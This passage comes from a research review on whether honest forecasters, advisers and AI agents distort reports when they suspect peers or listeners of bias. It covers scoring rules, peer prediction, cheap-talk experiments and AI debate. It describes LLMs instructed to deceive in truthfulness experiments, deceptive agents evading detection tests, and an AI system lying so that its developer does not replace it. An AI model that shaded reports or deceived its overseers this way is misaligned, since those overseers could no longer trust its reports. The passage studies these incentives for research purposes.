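Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about both their score and their rank should typically exaggerate their reports towards 0 or 1. This makes them look overconfident even if their beliefs are well calibrated, though a decision maker who adjusts correctly for the exaggeration can still get good probabilities. Some contestants do reason about their rivals in this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on the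 data-science platform Kaggle. Landgraf modelled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

A forecaster who is well ahead has the opposite incentive, whose strength depends on how widely it expects its rivals' reports to vary. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five independent events a 90% chance and expects its only rival to report 50% on all of them. If it reports 90%, it wins when at least four of the events happen, which has a 92% chance. If it reports just under 70%, it also wins when only three happen, which raises its chance of winning to 99%. But if it expects the rival to gamble by reporting 0% or 100% at random, lowering its reports in the same way improves its chance by only 0.3 percentage points.

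*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that such incentives can persist in long contests, although forecasters have often assumed that they fade. In the paper's example, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the others know nothing. If the true probability is 90% and there are at least 32 events, reporting 70% on every event always beats reporting close to 90%. But the gain from hedging can be tiny, because a forecaster who reports 90% against a rival at 50% over 32 events loses only about 8 times in 10,000.

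Monroe and colleagues also show that two forecasters report almost truthfully if each is unsure enough of the other's reports and neither expects to be far ahead. The chance of winning then rises almost in proportion to the score, so a forecaster who maximises its chance of winning also nearly maximises its expected score. In such a contest, a forecaster who suspects a rival of misreporting distorts its own reports less if it is unsure what the rival will report.

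A contest can restore honesty by choosing its winner partly at random. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without randomness can make truth strictly the best report. Their solution builds on Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), in which each forecaster's payment depends on how far its score exceeds the others' average. Witkowski and colleagues turn these differences into the odds of a lottery. With *n* forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each wins with probability

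1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others).

Nobody can influence the others' scores, so reporting truthfully is best whatever the others do. The drawback is that skill has little effect on the chance of winning. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if it reports 80% and 49.9% if it reports 91%. Even a perfect forecaster's chance of winning a lottery on one event cannot exceed 2/*n*.

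With many events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches certainty as the number of events grows. But the proof that honest reporting is still best assumes that forecasters see no connection between events, including between a rival's reports on different events. A forecaster who suspects that a rival habitually exaggerates sees such a connection, because the rival's report on one event would help predict its next one. The proof therefore doesn't cover the kind of suspicion that could cause an anticipation effect.

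### Paying for agreement

None of these rules works if nobody ever learns the right answer, as with matters of taste or forecasts about the distant future. Peer prediction instead pays agents according to how their reports relate to their peers' reports. The simplest version pays 1 if an agent's report matches a randomly chosen peer's report, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose agents rate something as "good" or "bad", and an agent with a "bad" signal expects an honest peer to say "bad" with probability 0.7. If it thinks a share *g* of its peers always say "good", it expects a truthful report to match a peer's with probability 0.7(1 − *g*), which exceeds one half only if *g* is below 2/7, or about 29%.

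| Suspected share who always say "good" | Expected payment for saying "bad" | Expected payment for saying "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.72 |

In the averaging model, a small suspicion caused a small change in the agent's report. Here, a payment-seeking agent ignores its suspicion up to the threshold and then abandons its signal completely. A false suspicion can also be self-fulfilling. If every agent suspects more than 29% of the others, they all say "good" and receive the full payment, and their reports appear to confirm the suspicion. Level-based models also depend on the starting assumption, because every higher level reports as the anchor does, whether the anchor always says "good" or is truthful.

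The threshold also depends on how common the agent's experience is. If an honest peer would say "bad" with probability *q*, telling the truth earns more than lying only while *g* is below 1 − 1/(2*q*), which is 44% for *q* = 0.9 and 9% for *q* = 0.55. When *q* is below 0.5, an agent with a minority view earns less by reporting it, even if it expects every peer to be honest.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser addressed this last problem in 2005. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) explains that their method uses a proper scoring rule and how informative each agent's signal is about the others' signals. It treats a report as a forecast of what a peer will say. Suppose an honest peer says "bad" 40% of the time when the agent has seen "bad", and 10% of the time when it has seen "good". If the agent reports "bad", the method treats this as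 a 40% forecast that the peer will say "bad" and scores it against the peer's actual report. An agent that trusts its peers to be honest now does best by reporting even a minority view honestly.

Suspicion can still lead an agent to misreport, however. Under the quadratic score, an agent prefers whichever forecast is closer to its belief, so after a "bad" signal it tells the truth only if it thinks a peer has more than a 25% chance of saying "bad". This means 0.4(1 − *g*) must exceed 0.25, so *g* must be below 37.5%. In the extreme case, when the peer's report has no connection with the agent's signal, a constant answer pays at least as well as honesty, according to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026).

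The method also requires its operator to know how agents' signals are related, and it has other equilibria that can pay more than truthful reporting. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* shows how to choose the scoring rule so that the truthful equilibrium pays best. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, in a large class of methods whose operator doesn't know how signals are related, truthful reporting can never pay strictly more than an agreement to swap labels, in which everyone says "good" for "bad" and the reverse. These results matter to agents that expect each other to choose the best-paid equilibrium, but an agent that expects its peers to shade their reports still does best by adjusting its own in response.

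Under Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), each agent gives its own answer and predicts the others' answers, and it earns a reward if its answer is more common than the group predicted. Here too, an agent that expects the others to be truthful does best by answering truthfully. The predictions are also useful for studying anticipation because they record what each agent expects its peers to report.

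### Payments that tolerate a dishonest peer

Later methods give each pair of agents several similar tasks and pay them according to the statistical relation between their reports. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, set out two properties such a payment needs. An agent must not be able to raise its payment by distorting its own reports, whatever the peer does, and the payment must average zero when the two agents' reports are unrelated. An agent therefore gains nothing by copying a peer who always says "good", because every report is statistically unrelated to a constant one.

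For two possible answers, one suitable measure is the determinant of the table of joint reports. It equals the probability that both agents say "good" times the probability that both say "bad", minus the product of the probabilities of the two kinds of mismatch. If "good" and "bad" are equally common and honest agents agree 70% of the time, the determinant is 0.35 × 0.35 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.10. It is zero if either agent always says "good". Suspicion therefore lowers the payment an honest agent expects without making any other strategy better. For example, an agent that suspects 60% of its peers of always saying "good" expects an average of 0.04 if it is honest and zero if it always says "good" too.

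This protection requires more data. Aznag and colleagues prove that with three or fewer shared tasks, the only payment with both properties is one that always averages zero. With four or five two-answer tasks, the only possibility is the determinant or a rescaled version of it. The proofs also assume that the tasks are alike and that each agent follows the same strategy on all of them, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that expects its peers to shade their reports only on politically sensitive questions.

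*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the determinant to language models. One model answers questions, and three others judge whether each answer is correct. The method splits the tasks into two halves. For each pair of judges, it computes a determinant from their reports in each half and pays the product of the two. Chen and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions above, reporting truthfully is each judge's best strategy whatever the others do. However, because the method multiplies the determinants, a judge who reverses every verdict earns as much as an honest one. The payment is also noisy. With four tasks and the 70% agreement used above, an honest pair would earn +1 in 6% of batches, −1 in 2% and nothing in the rest.

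After a formula repeatedly updated the judges' policies towards higher payments, their majority vote reached 87% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, compared with 78% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy rose from 60% to 71%. These results don't show how a model would respond if it suspected the other judges, because the formula updated the policies and the main experiments included no deliberately dishonest judges.

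Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, tested how well a related measure resists manipulation. They asked a model whether two responses came from the same source, rather than which was better. Even when they altered the responses to mislead the evaluator, their measure ranked a faithful pair above a problematic one 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for models that judged quality directly. They prove that an agent cannot gain by distorting its own information, whatever its peer's strategy. They also warn that this guarantee can fail if agents add shared but unhelpful content. An agent that expects its peers to do this may gain by doing the same.

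Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, came closest to testing how honesty is rewarded when peers are dishonest. In their method, an "expert" model predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing another's, and the second participant's reward is how much its answer improves the prediction. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, and an approximate equilibrium if beliefs differ but the groups are large and diverse. These proofs consider a single participant deviating while the rest stay honest.

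Qiu and colleagues then tested groups of four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with one, two or three copies instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored below the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored above them. With a much weaker expert of 360 million parameters, honest participants generally scored higher, although the results were mixed when three of the four deceived. The researchers also changed one participant's answer while holding the others fixed, and with the weak expert, honest answers scored higher overall at every number of deceivers.

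The protection thus depended on the choice of expert, and Qiu and colleagues suggest validating that choice on questions with known answers. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematics topics but −0.56 for general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with worse answers. The experiments measure how honest answers score in a group with a given number of deceivers, but they don't test whether a model that expects deceivers changes its own answer.

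### What protection costs

If the outcome will become known, the simplest way to protect honesty is to score each agent's sealed report separately, but then agents cannot learn from each other. For example, two agents may each have a "yes" signal that is right 80% of the time. Both report 80%, so their average is also 80%, although the two signals together support 94%. A program could multiply the odds instead of averaging, but it would then double-count any evidence the agents share.

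A market combines the evidence itself, and Hanson shows that the operator's total payment depends only on the first and last prices, however many agents trade. The market is also fairly robust to false suspicion, at least in the two-signal example. If both agents are honest but the second gives the first a 50% chance of being an upward manipulator, the final price has a mean squared error of 0.011, measured against the probability that the two signals support. A plain average of two sealed reports has a slightly larger error of 0.014.

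If nobody will learn the correct answer, a developer can protect honest reports by collecting several similar tasks and paying agents based on how their reports relate across those tasks, though these payments are noisy. Paying for simple agreement costs less, but it is safe only if agents expect few peers to shade their reports.

All these guarantees assume that an agent cares only about the payment, so they give little protection against reputational shading. In the earlier example of a forecaster that believes 90% but reports 75%, the quadratic score penalises the lower report by only 0.0225 points out of 1.

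## Theory of debate and advice: why an honest speaker may change what it says

Scoring rules only work on reports that a program can score. Many agents instead advise a person or another system that makes the decision, and they can influence only what that listener believes. Economists call such communication cheap talk, because messages affect payoffs only through the beliefs they produce. If the listener expects exaggeration, a true statement may leave it with a false belief, and an honest speaker then has to decide whether it cares about making true statements or producing true beliefs.

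### A listener who subtracts

Experimenters often study this problem with a five-state game. A sender learns a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and sends a message naming one of the five. A receiver sees only the message and picks a number. The receiver wants to pick the true number, but the sender wants the pick to be two higher. With a conflict this large, no message carries information in equilibrium, because senders with low numbers would copy any message that led to high picks.

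In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) modelled lying among players who may not be fully rational. The starting example is the Allies' feint at Calais before the Normandy landings. In some versions of the model, rational players exploit less rational ones without being fooled. Applied to the five-state game, this approach gives a level-k chain that starts from literal meaning. The level-0 sender names the true number, and a credulous receiver picks whatever number it hears. A sender who expects a credulous receiver adds two to the true number, or says "5" if the total would be higher than 5. A receiver who expects that sender subtracts two. In laboratory versions of the game, many people go about this far along the chain.

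Now suppose an honest speaker, who wants the receiver to pick the true number, faces the receiver who subtracts two and never picks below 1.

| True number | Pick after a true message | Message that brings the pick closest to the truth | Resulting pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | "1", "2" or "3" | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | "4" | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | "5" | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | "5" | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | "5" | 3 |

If the speaker truthfully says "3", the receiver picks 1. To make the receiver pick 3, the speaker has to say "5". It cannot convey a 4 or a 5, because the scale has no higher message. Always telling the truth gives an average squared error of 2.6, while choosing the best message lowers it to 1. The receiver would get an error of 2 by ignoring the speaker and always picking 3, so its false suspicion makes it do worse with a truthful speaker than with no speaker.

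A more careful receiver would notice that exaggerators say "5" when the number is 3, 4 or 5, and would pick 4 after hearing "5". The speaker can then convey a 4, but not a 3 or a 5. The result changes again if the receiver is unsure whether the sender is truthful. Suppose it expects a truthful sender with probability 40% and an exaggerator with probability 60%, like the level-2 player in the earlier cognitive hierarchy example. If this receiver minimises its squared error, it picks 1 after "1", 2 after "2", 1.8 after "3", 2.8 after "4" and about 4.2 after "5". Saying "3" leads to a lower pick than saying "2" because only a truthful sender says "2". A speaker who knows the number is 3 therefore does best by saying "4".

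By honesty, people usually mean both not lying and not deceiving, but these cases separate the two. Whether a statement is a lie depends on the accepted meaning of its words, while whether it deceives depends on the belief that the speaker expects it to produce. The truth-telling agent defined earlier says "3", which is true, but if it knows that the receiver will then pick 1, it knowingly leaves the receiver with a false belief. The accuracy-seeking agent says "5" to convey the 3, which is false but deceives no one.

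The accuracy-seeking agent also has to guess correctly how suspicious the receiver is. Suppose the number is 3, and the agent thinks there is a probability *p* that the receiver will subtract two from its report, and that otherwise the receiver will believe it. The expected squared error is 4*p* if the agent says "3" and 4(1 − *p*) if it says "5". If it says "4", the error is always 1, because a suspicious receiver picks 2 and a credulous one picks 4. Saying "4" is therefore best whenever *p* is between 25% and 75%, even though the report is false and neither kind of receiver would infer the right number from it.

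If every honest speaker inflates its numbers this way, receivers are right to subtract two, and their suspicion appears justified even though nobody meant to mislead them. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, calls such adjustment innocuous as long as listeners can work out the meaning from the words, because then only the labels have changed. In the five-state game, listeners can do this only when the speaker's number is 1 or 2, since speakers with a 3, 4 or 5 all say "5".

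### An adviser with a reputation to protect

Morris focuses mainly on a more harmful case, in which the speaker withholds information so that the listener will trust the speaker later. One of Morris's examples is a financial adviser who may be trying to sell off unwanted stock. A client wants to know whether an asset will do well (state 1) or badly (state 0), which are equally likely. The adviser's private signal is right with probability γ, where 1/2 < γ < 1. The adviser announces 0 or 1, and the client chooses an action *a*, such as the share of savings to invest. The client's loss is the squared difference between *a* and the state, so the best action equals the probability the client gives to state 1.

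With probability λ the adviser is good and wants exactly what the client wants. Otherwise the adviser is bad and wants the highest possible action regardless of the signal. After the client acts, both learn the true state, and the client revises the probability that the adviser is good. The two then play once more with a new asset.

The solution starts from the second period, where the adviser no longer has a reputation to protect. A good adviser reports the signal and a bad one always says 1. After a 0, the client knows that the adviser is good and chooses 1 − γ. After a 1, the client discounts the message in the same way as the earlier agent whose peer might always say "yes". With λ as the chance that the adviser is honest, the action is

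*a* = (1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ).

With a signal that is right 80% of the time, the client's action is 0.8 if the client is sure the adviser is good, 0.7 if the client puts the probability of that (λ) at 80%, and 0.6 if λ is 50%. A better reputation gives the adviser more influence, which both types want, but the good adviser wants it only to help the client make better decisions.

In the first period, that reputation is at stake. Morris shows that, if messages carry any information, the bad adviser must say 1 more often than the good one. If this were not so, saying 1 would not harm an adviser's reputation, so the bad adviser would always say 1, which is a contradiction. Saying 0 therefore always raises the adviser's reputation and saying 1 always lowers it, even when the asset then does well. Suppose λ is 50% and the bad adviser always says 1. If a good adviser says 1 and turns out to be right,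 their reputation falls from 50% to 44%, because a bad adviser would certainly have said 1 too. If they say 0 and turn out to be wrong, it rises to 100%.

A good adviser with a 0 signal has no reason to misreport it. One with a 1 signal has to choose between helping the client now and being believed later. The table applies Morris's formulas to a signal that is right 80% of the time. It assumes that the bad adviser cares equally about both periods and therefore always says 1. The last column shows how many times more important the second decision must be than the first before a good adviser would rather lie.

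| Chance that the adviser is good | Client's action after "1" | Reputation after a correct "1" | Reputation after a wrong "1" | Importance of the second decision at which lying pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.70 | 76% | 44% | 35 times |
| 50% | 0.60 | 44% | 17% | 12 times |
| 20% | 0.53 | 17% | 5% | 8 times |

The more suspicious the client is, the less a good adviser has to care about the future before it lies. The thresholds are high because the adviser cares only about influencing one later decision. Morris notes that his first-period analysis does not depend on why the adviser values reputation, so an AI system that expects its developer to replace it if it looks biased could reach the threshold much more easily. A longer relationship has mixed effects, because a truthful adviser would eventually earn a good reputation anyway, but lying speeds this up and a patient adviser loses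 little by it.

Lying by good advisers also gives them more reason to lie. Suppose λ is 50% and the client knows that a good adviser with a 1 signal says 0 half the time, while the bad adviser still always says 1. The client's action after "1" falls from 0.60 to 0.56, and the action after "0" rises from 0.20 to 0.40. A false 0 now raises the client's expected loss by only 0.10, compared with 0.32 when good advisers were truthful. A correct "1" also leaves the adviser with a reputation of 29% instead of 44%.

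The bad adviser then also has less reason to say 1, since saying it persuades the client less and damages the adviser's reputation more. Morris proves that if the second period matters enough, this process continues until advisers convey no information in the first period. Good advisers want so strongly to look different from bad ones that both kinds end up sounding the same. This happens only when the current decision matters little compared with later ones, so the client loses information on the decisions where it is worth least.

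Two benefits can offset this loss. Through the discipline effect, a bad adviser who wants to be believed later sometimes reports a 0 signal truthfully. Through the sorting effect, the client learns from the first period which kind of adviser they probably have. If good advisers still tell the truth, both effects help the client, and judging advisers by their advice is worthwhile. If communication has collapsed, the client learns nothing about the asset or the adviser, so neither effect occurs. Between these cases, judging advisers by their advice can help or hurt the client overall.

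In Morris's model, the client has correct beliefs about how many advisers are bad, so advisers' concern for their reputations leaves the client with less information but does not bias its average action, which stays at 0.5. If the client's suspicion is false, the average action is also too low, as it was for the agent that wrongly suspected its peer of always saying "yes". A good adviser has the same incentive to lie whether or not any bad advisers exist, because the incentive depends only on what the adviser thinks the client believes.

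The result depends on which bias the client suspects. If bad advisers wanted the client to be wrong, instead of always wanting a high action, telling the truth would not damage a good adviser's reputation. The same is true if some bad advisers push upwards and others downwards, at least when there are only two signals. With more signals, Morris expects messages to cluster in the middle of the scale. An operator's general warning to a forecaster about "manipulation" should therefore cause a different distortion from a warning about exaggerated risks.

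Morris also identifies conditions that favour honesty. A good adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake has a reason not to lie that does not weaken as lying spreads, which makes it more likely that the client can tell good advisers from bad. The weight *c* on misreporting in the averaging model plays the same role. Honesty is also favoured when the client can commit to paying for accurate advice. If the adviser can later prove what the signal was, concern for reputation supports honesty instead of undermining it. The collapse therefore threatens "soft" information, such as an expert's overall impression, more than "hard" information that others can check.

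### Simulated agents that learn to doubt

The models so far assume a particular suspicion and show its effects. Computer scientists have also built agents that become deceptive or sceptical simply by reasoning about each other. *Emergent deception and skepticism via theory of mind* (Schulz, Alon and colleagues), a workshop paper, presents such a simulation, and *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) gives the full analysis. As in the level-k model, each agent assumes that the other reasons exactly one step less deeply. Each agent maximises its own reward, with no separate reward for deceiving or doubting.

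A buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller watches, works out which fruit the buyer probably prefers, and sets prices for a later sale. A naive buyer picks the fruit that is most worth the walk. If it walks eight steps for an apple, the seller infers that apples are worth at least eight to it and sets the next price just below that. A buyer that foresees this will take a nearby apple even if it prefers oranges, so that the seller will charge less for oranges later.

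A seller who foresees that trick ignores the choice of a very close fruit, since a deceptive buyer would take it whatever its preferences. The seller still treats a longer walk as strong evidence, because a deceiver would rarely walk that far. When the researchers added a buyer who reasoned one step further, that buyer had few new ways to deceive the seller. Selective scepticism thus protected the seller. A sincere buyer who prefers the nearby apple is worse off, however, because the seller no longer learns anything from its choice.

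Scepticism does more harm when it is misplaced. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates a bargaining game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers part of one unit of money, and if the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. Naive senders start with very low offers, raise them after a rejection and lower them after an acceptance. Random senders make random offers regardless of the response. A receiver who recognises a naive sender rejects its low offers until they improve, but has no reason to reject a worthwhile offer from a random sender. A deceptive sender can therefore open with an offer of 0.1 to 0.4 to look random, then offer the bare minimum.

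A sceptical receiver who expects this trick gets a larger share from the deceptive sender than a less sophisticated receiver does. But the sceptical receiver needs about five rounds to recognise a sender that really is random, compared with two for the less sophisticated receiver. It does worst against a naive sender, whose low offers don't match what it expects from a deceiver. It concludes that the offers are random and accepts them, so it never learns that rejecting one would have brought a better offer. An AI agent that stops consulting a suspected peer could also hold on to a mistaken belief, because it no longer sees the evidence that would clear that peer.

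An agent can also defend itself without understanding the deception. In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a receiver checks whether a sender's offers look like those of any type of sender it knows. It compresses the sequence of offers with gzip and compares the result with 200 simulated sequences for each type. It also checks whether its earnings are within the expected range. If no known type passes both tests, the receiver rejects every remaining offer, which lowers both players' earnings.

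A deceptive sender who knows about these tests has to vary its offers and leave the receiver with a more plausible income. Alon and colleagues found that the threat narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings. But when they made the tests too sensitive, the receiver flagged senders that were in fact random and lowered its own reward. Against one kind of deceptive sender, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with using no tests. Such tests could also give an honest forecaster who knows about them and has unusual evidence a reason to make its report look more typical, which is reputational shading.

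### Debate and the cost of exposing a lie

An adviser in Morris's model has nobody to contradict them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018, which adds an opponent with a reason to contradict the speaker, arguing that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The debaters take turns making short statements, and the one the judge favours wins at the other's expense.

The argument is strongest when the debaters can narrow a dispute down. Suppose one debater claims that a calculation with 1,000 steps gives a certain total, and the other disagrees. They compare their values at the halfway point. If these differ, the error is in the first half. Otherwise, it is in the second. After ten halvings, the judge has to check only one step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei used a similar idea to show that, in theory, a judge with limited time could settle any question that a computer can solve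 with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Without a debate, the same judge could settle far fewer questions.

This result holds even when the opponent is willing to lie, provided that both debaters play optimally to win, which includes finding the flaw in a false argument, and that the judge decides correctly once the dispute is small enough to check. Under these conditions, expecting the opponent to lie is harmless because the honest side can win anyway. The expectation causes trouble when a judge who cannot check the claims discounts both sides for exaggeration, or when a debater doubts that the judge will recognise an exposed lie.

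For example, suppose the evidence for one answer deserves 3 points out of 5 and the evidence for the other deserves 2, but the debater defending the second answer claims 4. A judge who subtracts two points from every claim scores the honest 3 as 1 and the exaggerated 4 as 2, and picks the wrong answer. The honest debater could win by claiming 5 or by showing that the opponent's evidence is worth only 2. Both lead the judge to the right answer, but only exposing the exaggeration gives the judge a reason to stop subtracting from honest claims.

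A simple calculation shows when exposing a lie is better than copying it. Let *r* be the chance that the judge sides with an honest debater who exposes a lie, and let *c* be the cost of exposing it, measured as a share of the value of winning. The cost might be computing time or part of a limited number of words. Two honest debaters each win half the time, as do two liars. If a debater thinks its opponent will lie with probability *q*, honesty pays when

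*r* > ½ + *qc*.

If exposure doesn't lower a debater's payoff, the debater should be honest whenever the judge does better than chance, regardless of *q*, the probability it assigns to its opponent lying. If exposure does lower the payoff, suspicion can matter. When the judge is right 60% of the time and exposure lowers the payoff by 0.15, a debater should be honest if *q* is below two thirds and lie if it is above. Two debaters who wrongly suspect each other this strongly will both lie, even though each would have been honest against an opponent it trusted. When the judge is right 80% of the time, exposure would have to lower the payoff by more than 0.3 for lying to be worthwhile, even if the debater were certain that its opponent would lie.

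A lie is easy to check when it conflicts with something specific that the judge can examine, such as a quotation, a line of arithmetic or the output of a program. Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate beat direct question answering when the debaters could see a source article that the judge could not. Results were mixed on tasks without this information gap. A debater also has less reason to rely on exposing lies when the judge is a weak model, because in the 2026 debate experiments described earlier, human judges corrected their judgments but weaker AI judges did not.

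A judge also cannot assume that a debater has found a flaw when it objects, or that it has looked for one when it agrees. Qian had groups of two or three language models discuss 50 opinion questions and told them at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group, the models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. In more than 90% of comparisons, a model ended with the answer it had started with. The models were not competing before a judge and the questions had no correct answers, but the results suggest that how much models say they disagree can depend more on their instructions than on any change in their views.

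A false argument is hard to check when it has many plausible steps and neither debater can find the bad one. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge a specific error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to reduce it. One system breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, as long as the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in those estimates.

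Some claims contain no step that a judge can check at the time. Suppose one debater gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and another gives it 80%, because they weigh the same facts differently. Neither can prove the other wrong before the vote, so the judge has to decide how far to discount each number. An honest debater who expects a discount has the same reason to inflate its report as the speaker in the five-state game.

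## Experiments with people who send and read biased messages

Since the 1990s, economists have had people play sender-receiver games, such as the five-state game, for real money. The results show how much senders exaggerate and how much receivers discount their messages. To measure the anticipation effect, an experiment would also need a second sender, and would have to change only what the first sender believes about the second. The experiments with two senders don't fully isolate that change, but they give a rough idea of how large the effect might be.

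### One sender and one receiver

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, drew the number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and let the receiver pick any whole number from 1 to 9. In the version with the largest conflict, the sender wanted the pick to be 4 above the true number. In equilibrium, no message should carry any information in this version, but the messages people sent did. When senders said "5", the true number was below 5 in 60% of cases, exactly 5 in 29% and above 5 in 11%. The true number averaged 3.25 in these cases, compared with the average of 5 expected if the message were uninformative. Economists call this overcommunication, and Cai and Wang found no clear sign of it fading over 31 rounds.

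The message "5" was literally true less than a third of the time, but a receiver who knew how people exaggerate could still learn a good deal from it. Cai and Wang explained the pattern with the level-k chain that starts from literal meaning, and matched about 75% of their subjects to one of its types. The misreporting would not have been visible from average earnings alone, which were close to the equilibrium prediction because the gains and losses from pairing people at different levels largely offset each other.

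Wang, Spezio and Camerer ran the five-state game in 2010 while tracking senders' eye movements, and they too explained their results with the level-k model. Hsieh and Wang repeated the game without eye tracking in *Cheap Talk Games* (2016), using 118 students in Taiwan. In each round, both players knew whether the sender wanted the receiver to pick the true number or a number 1 or 2 above it. Hsieh and Wang classified 12% to 14% of senders as truthful and 39% as level 1, meaning that they exaggerated as if the receiver would believe them. When the same people played a simpler game with three numbers, the share at level 1 fell to 25% and more senders behaved like level 2. Depth of reasoning therefore depends partly on the task, so an estimate from one game may not apply to another.

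Almost nobody misreported when the players' interests coincided. In the five-number game, senders gave a false number in 8 of 245 such rounds, and receivers departed from the message in 4. In the three-number game, senders were truthful in all 542 rounds, and receivers disbelieved them twice. This fits the averaging model, in which nobody departs from the truth if the anchor is truthful. But the experimenters had told both sides that their interests coincided, so neither was likely to suspect the other wrongly.

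When senders' and receivers' interests conflicted, receivers discounted the messages, though not very accurately. After hearing "5", Hsieh and Wang's receivers picked 3.4 on average, slightly below the 4 that would have earned them the most given what senders had actually done.

None of these experiments had a second sender, so they don't show how an honest speaker responds to another speaker. They show how people respond when they expect a listener to be credulous or know that a speaker is biased.

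### A taste for truth, or short reasoning

People might tell more of the truth than theory predicts because they dislike lying, or because they think only a step or two ahead and expect the receiver to believe them. If they come to expect disbelief, people who tell the truth because it benefits them will stop, but those who dislike lying may continue.

In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) tried to separate the two in an experiment with 240 students in Hong Kong. In the main treatment, two people shared each role. Before choosing, each wrote to their teammate about what they expected the other side to do and what their own side should do. The computer then randomly selected one teammate's choice to carry out, so both had a reason to explain themselves properly.

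In the first game, the sender saw a colour, blue or green. If it was blue, both sides earned most from the same action. If it was green, the receiver's best action left the sender with the lowest payment, and the sender did best if the receiver chose the safe action. The sender could say "blue", "green" or "either". Senders seemed to care more about earnings than honesty, although about 80% of their messages were literally true. 85% of messages were the ones that would earn the sender most if the receiver acted as the sender expected. Concern for earnings appeared in 95% of the written explanations, and a wish to be truthful for its own sake in only 6%. When the colour was green, senders said "green" just 4% of the time and "either" 53% of the time. Saying "either" was true but tended to steer the receiver towards the safe action.

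The same people later watched two computerised dice and were asked to report the lower number. They earned more for reporting a higher number, and no other player was involved. Only 28% reported truthfully, and 58% falsely claimed a six. Senders who were truthful about the dice had also told the truth more often in the colour game (89% against 75%), but in another game with a receiver the difference was small and not significant. A person's honesty when alone therefore poorly predicts what they will tell someone whose reaction matters to them. If language models are similar, a benchmark that tests honesty without any suspected peers may not predict well how a model reports when it has some.

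In that other game, expecting suspicion changed what senders reported. The sender announced a choice of heads or tails, then both players chose, and the sender earned more if the choices matched while the receiver earned more if they differed. In 30% of cases, senders expected the receiver to treat the announcement as a lie. In 25% of cases, they announced their true choice when this was also the best way to make money, which made sense only if they expected disbelief. Lafky and colleagues note that Sutter found similar behaviour in 2009, with a significant share of senders deceiving people by telling them the truth. Expecting distrust led these self-interested senders to tell the truth, whereas the honest speaker in the five-state game must send a false message to lead a distrustful receiver to the right number.

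Lafky and colleagues also cite an experiment on vague language with 42 subjects, in which Wood estimated both how deeply people reason and how many are honest. Wood likewise found that limited reasoning was more important. When senders had to name a single number, only 15% of their messages were truthful. When they could also name a range, 45% of messages were ranges, and 57% of those ranges contained the true number. A cognitive hierarchy model with some honest types classified about a quarter of the subjects as moderately honest, meaning that they would give up some money to avoid a literal falsehood. Most senders exaggerated by one or two steps, and most receivers discounted messages by one or two steps.

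A moderately honest sender who sees that the hidden number is 1 can say "1, 2 or 3", which is true but still raises the receiver's estimate. People who dislike lying can therefore shade their reports without saying anything false, if they are allowed to be vague. An adviser who writes a paragraph has this option, unlike a forecaster who must give a single probability. According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, most laboratory studies offer senders only a limited set of messages, typically the possible values of the hidden number. These studies may therefore miss much of the shading that honest speakers would do in ordinary language.

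### Two senders with opposite biases

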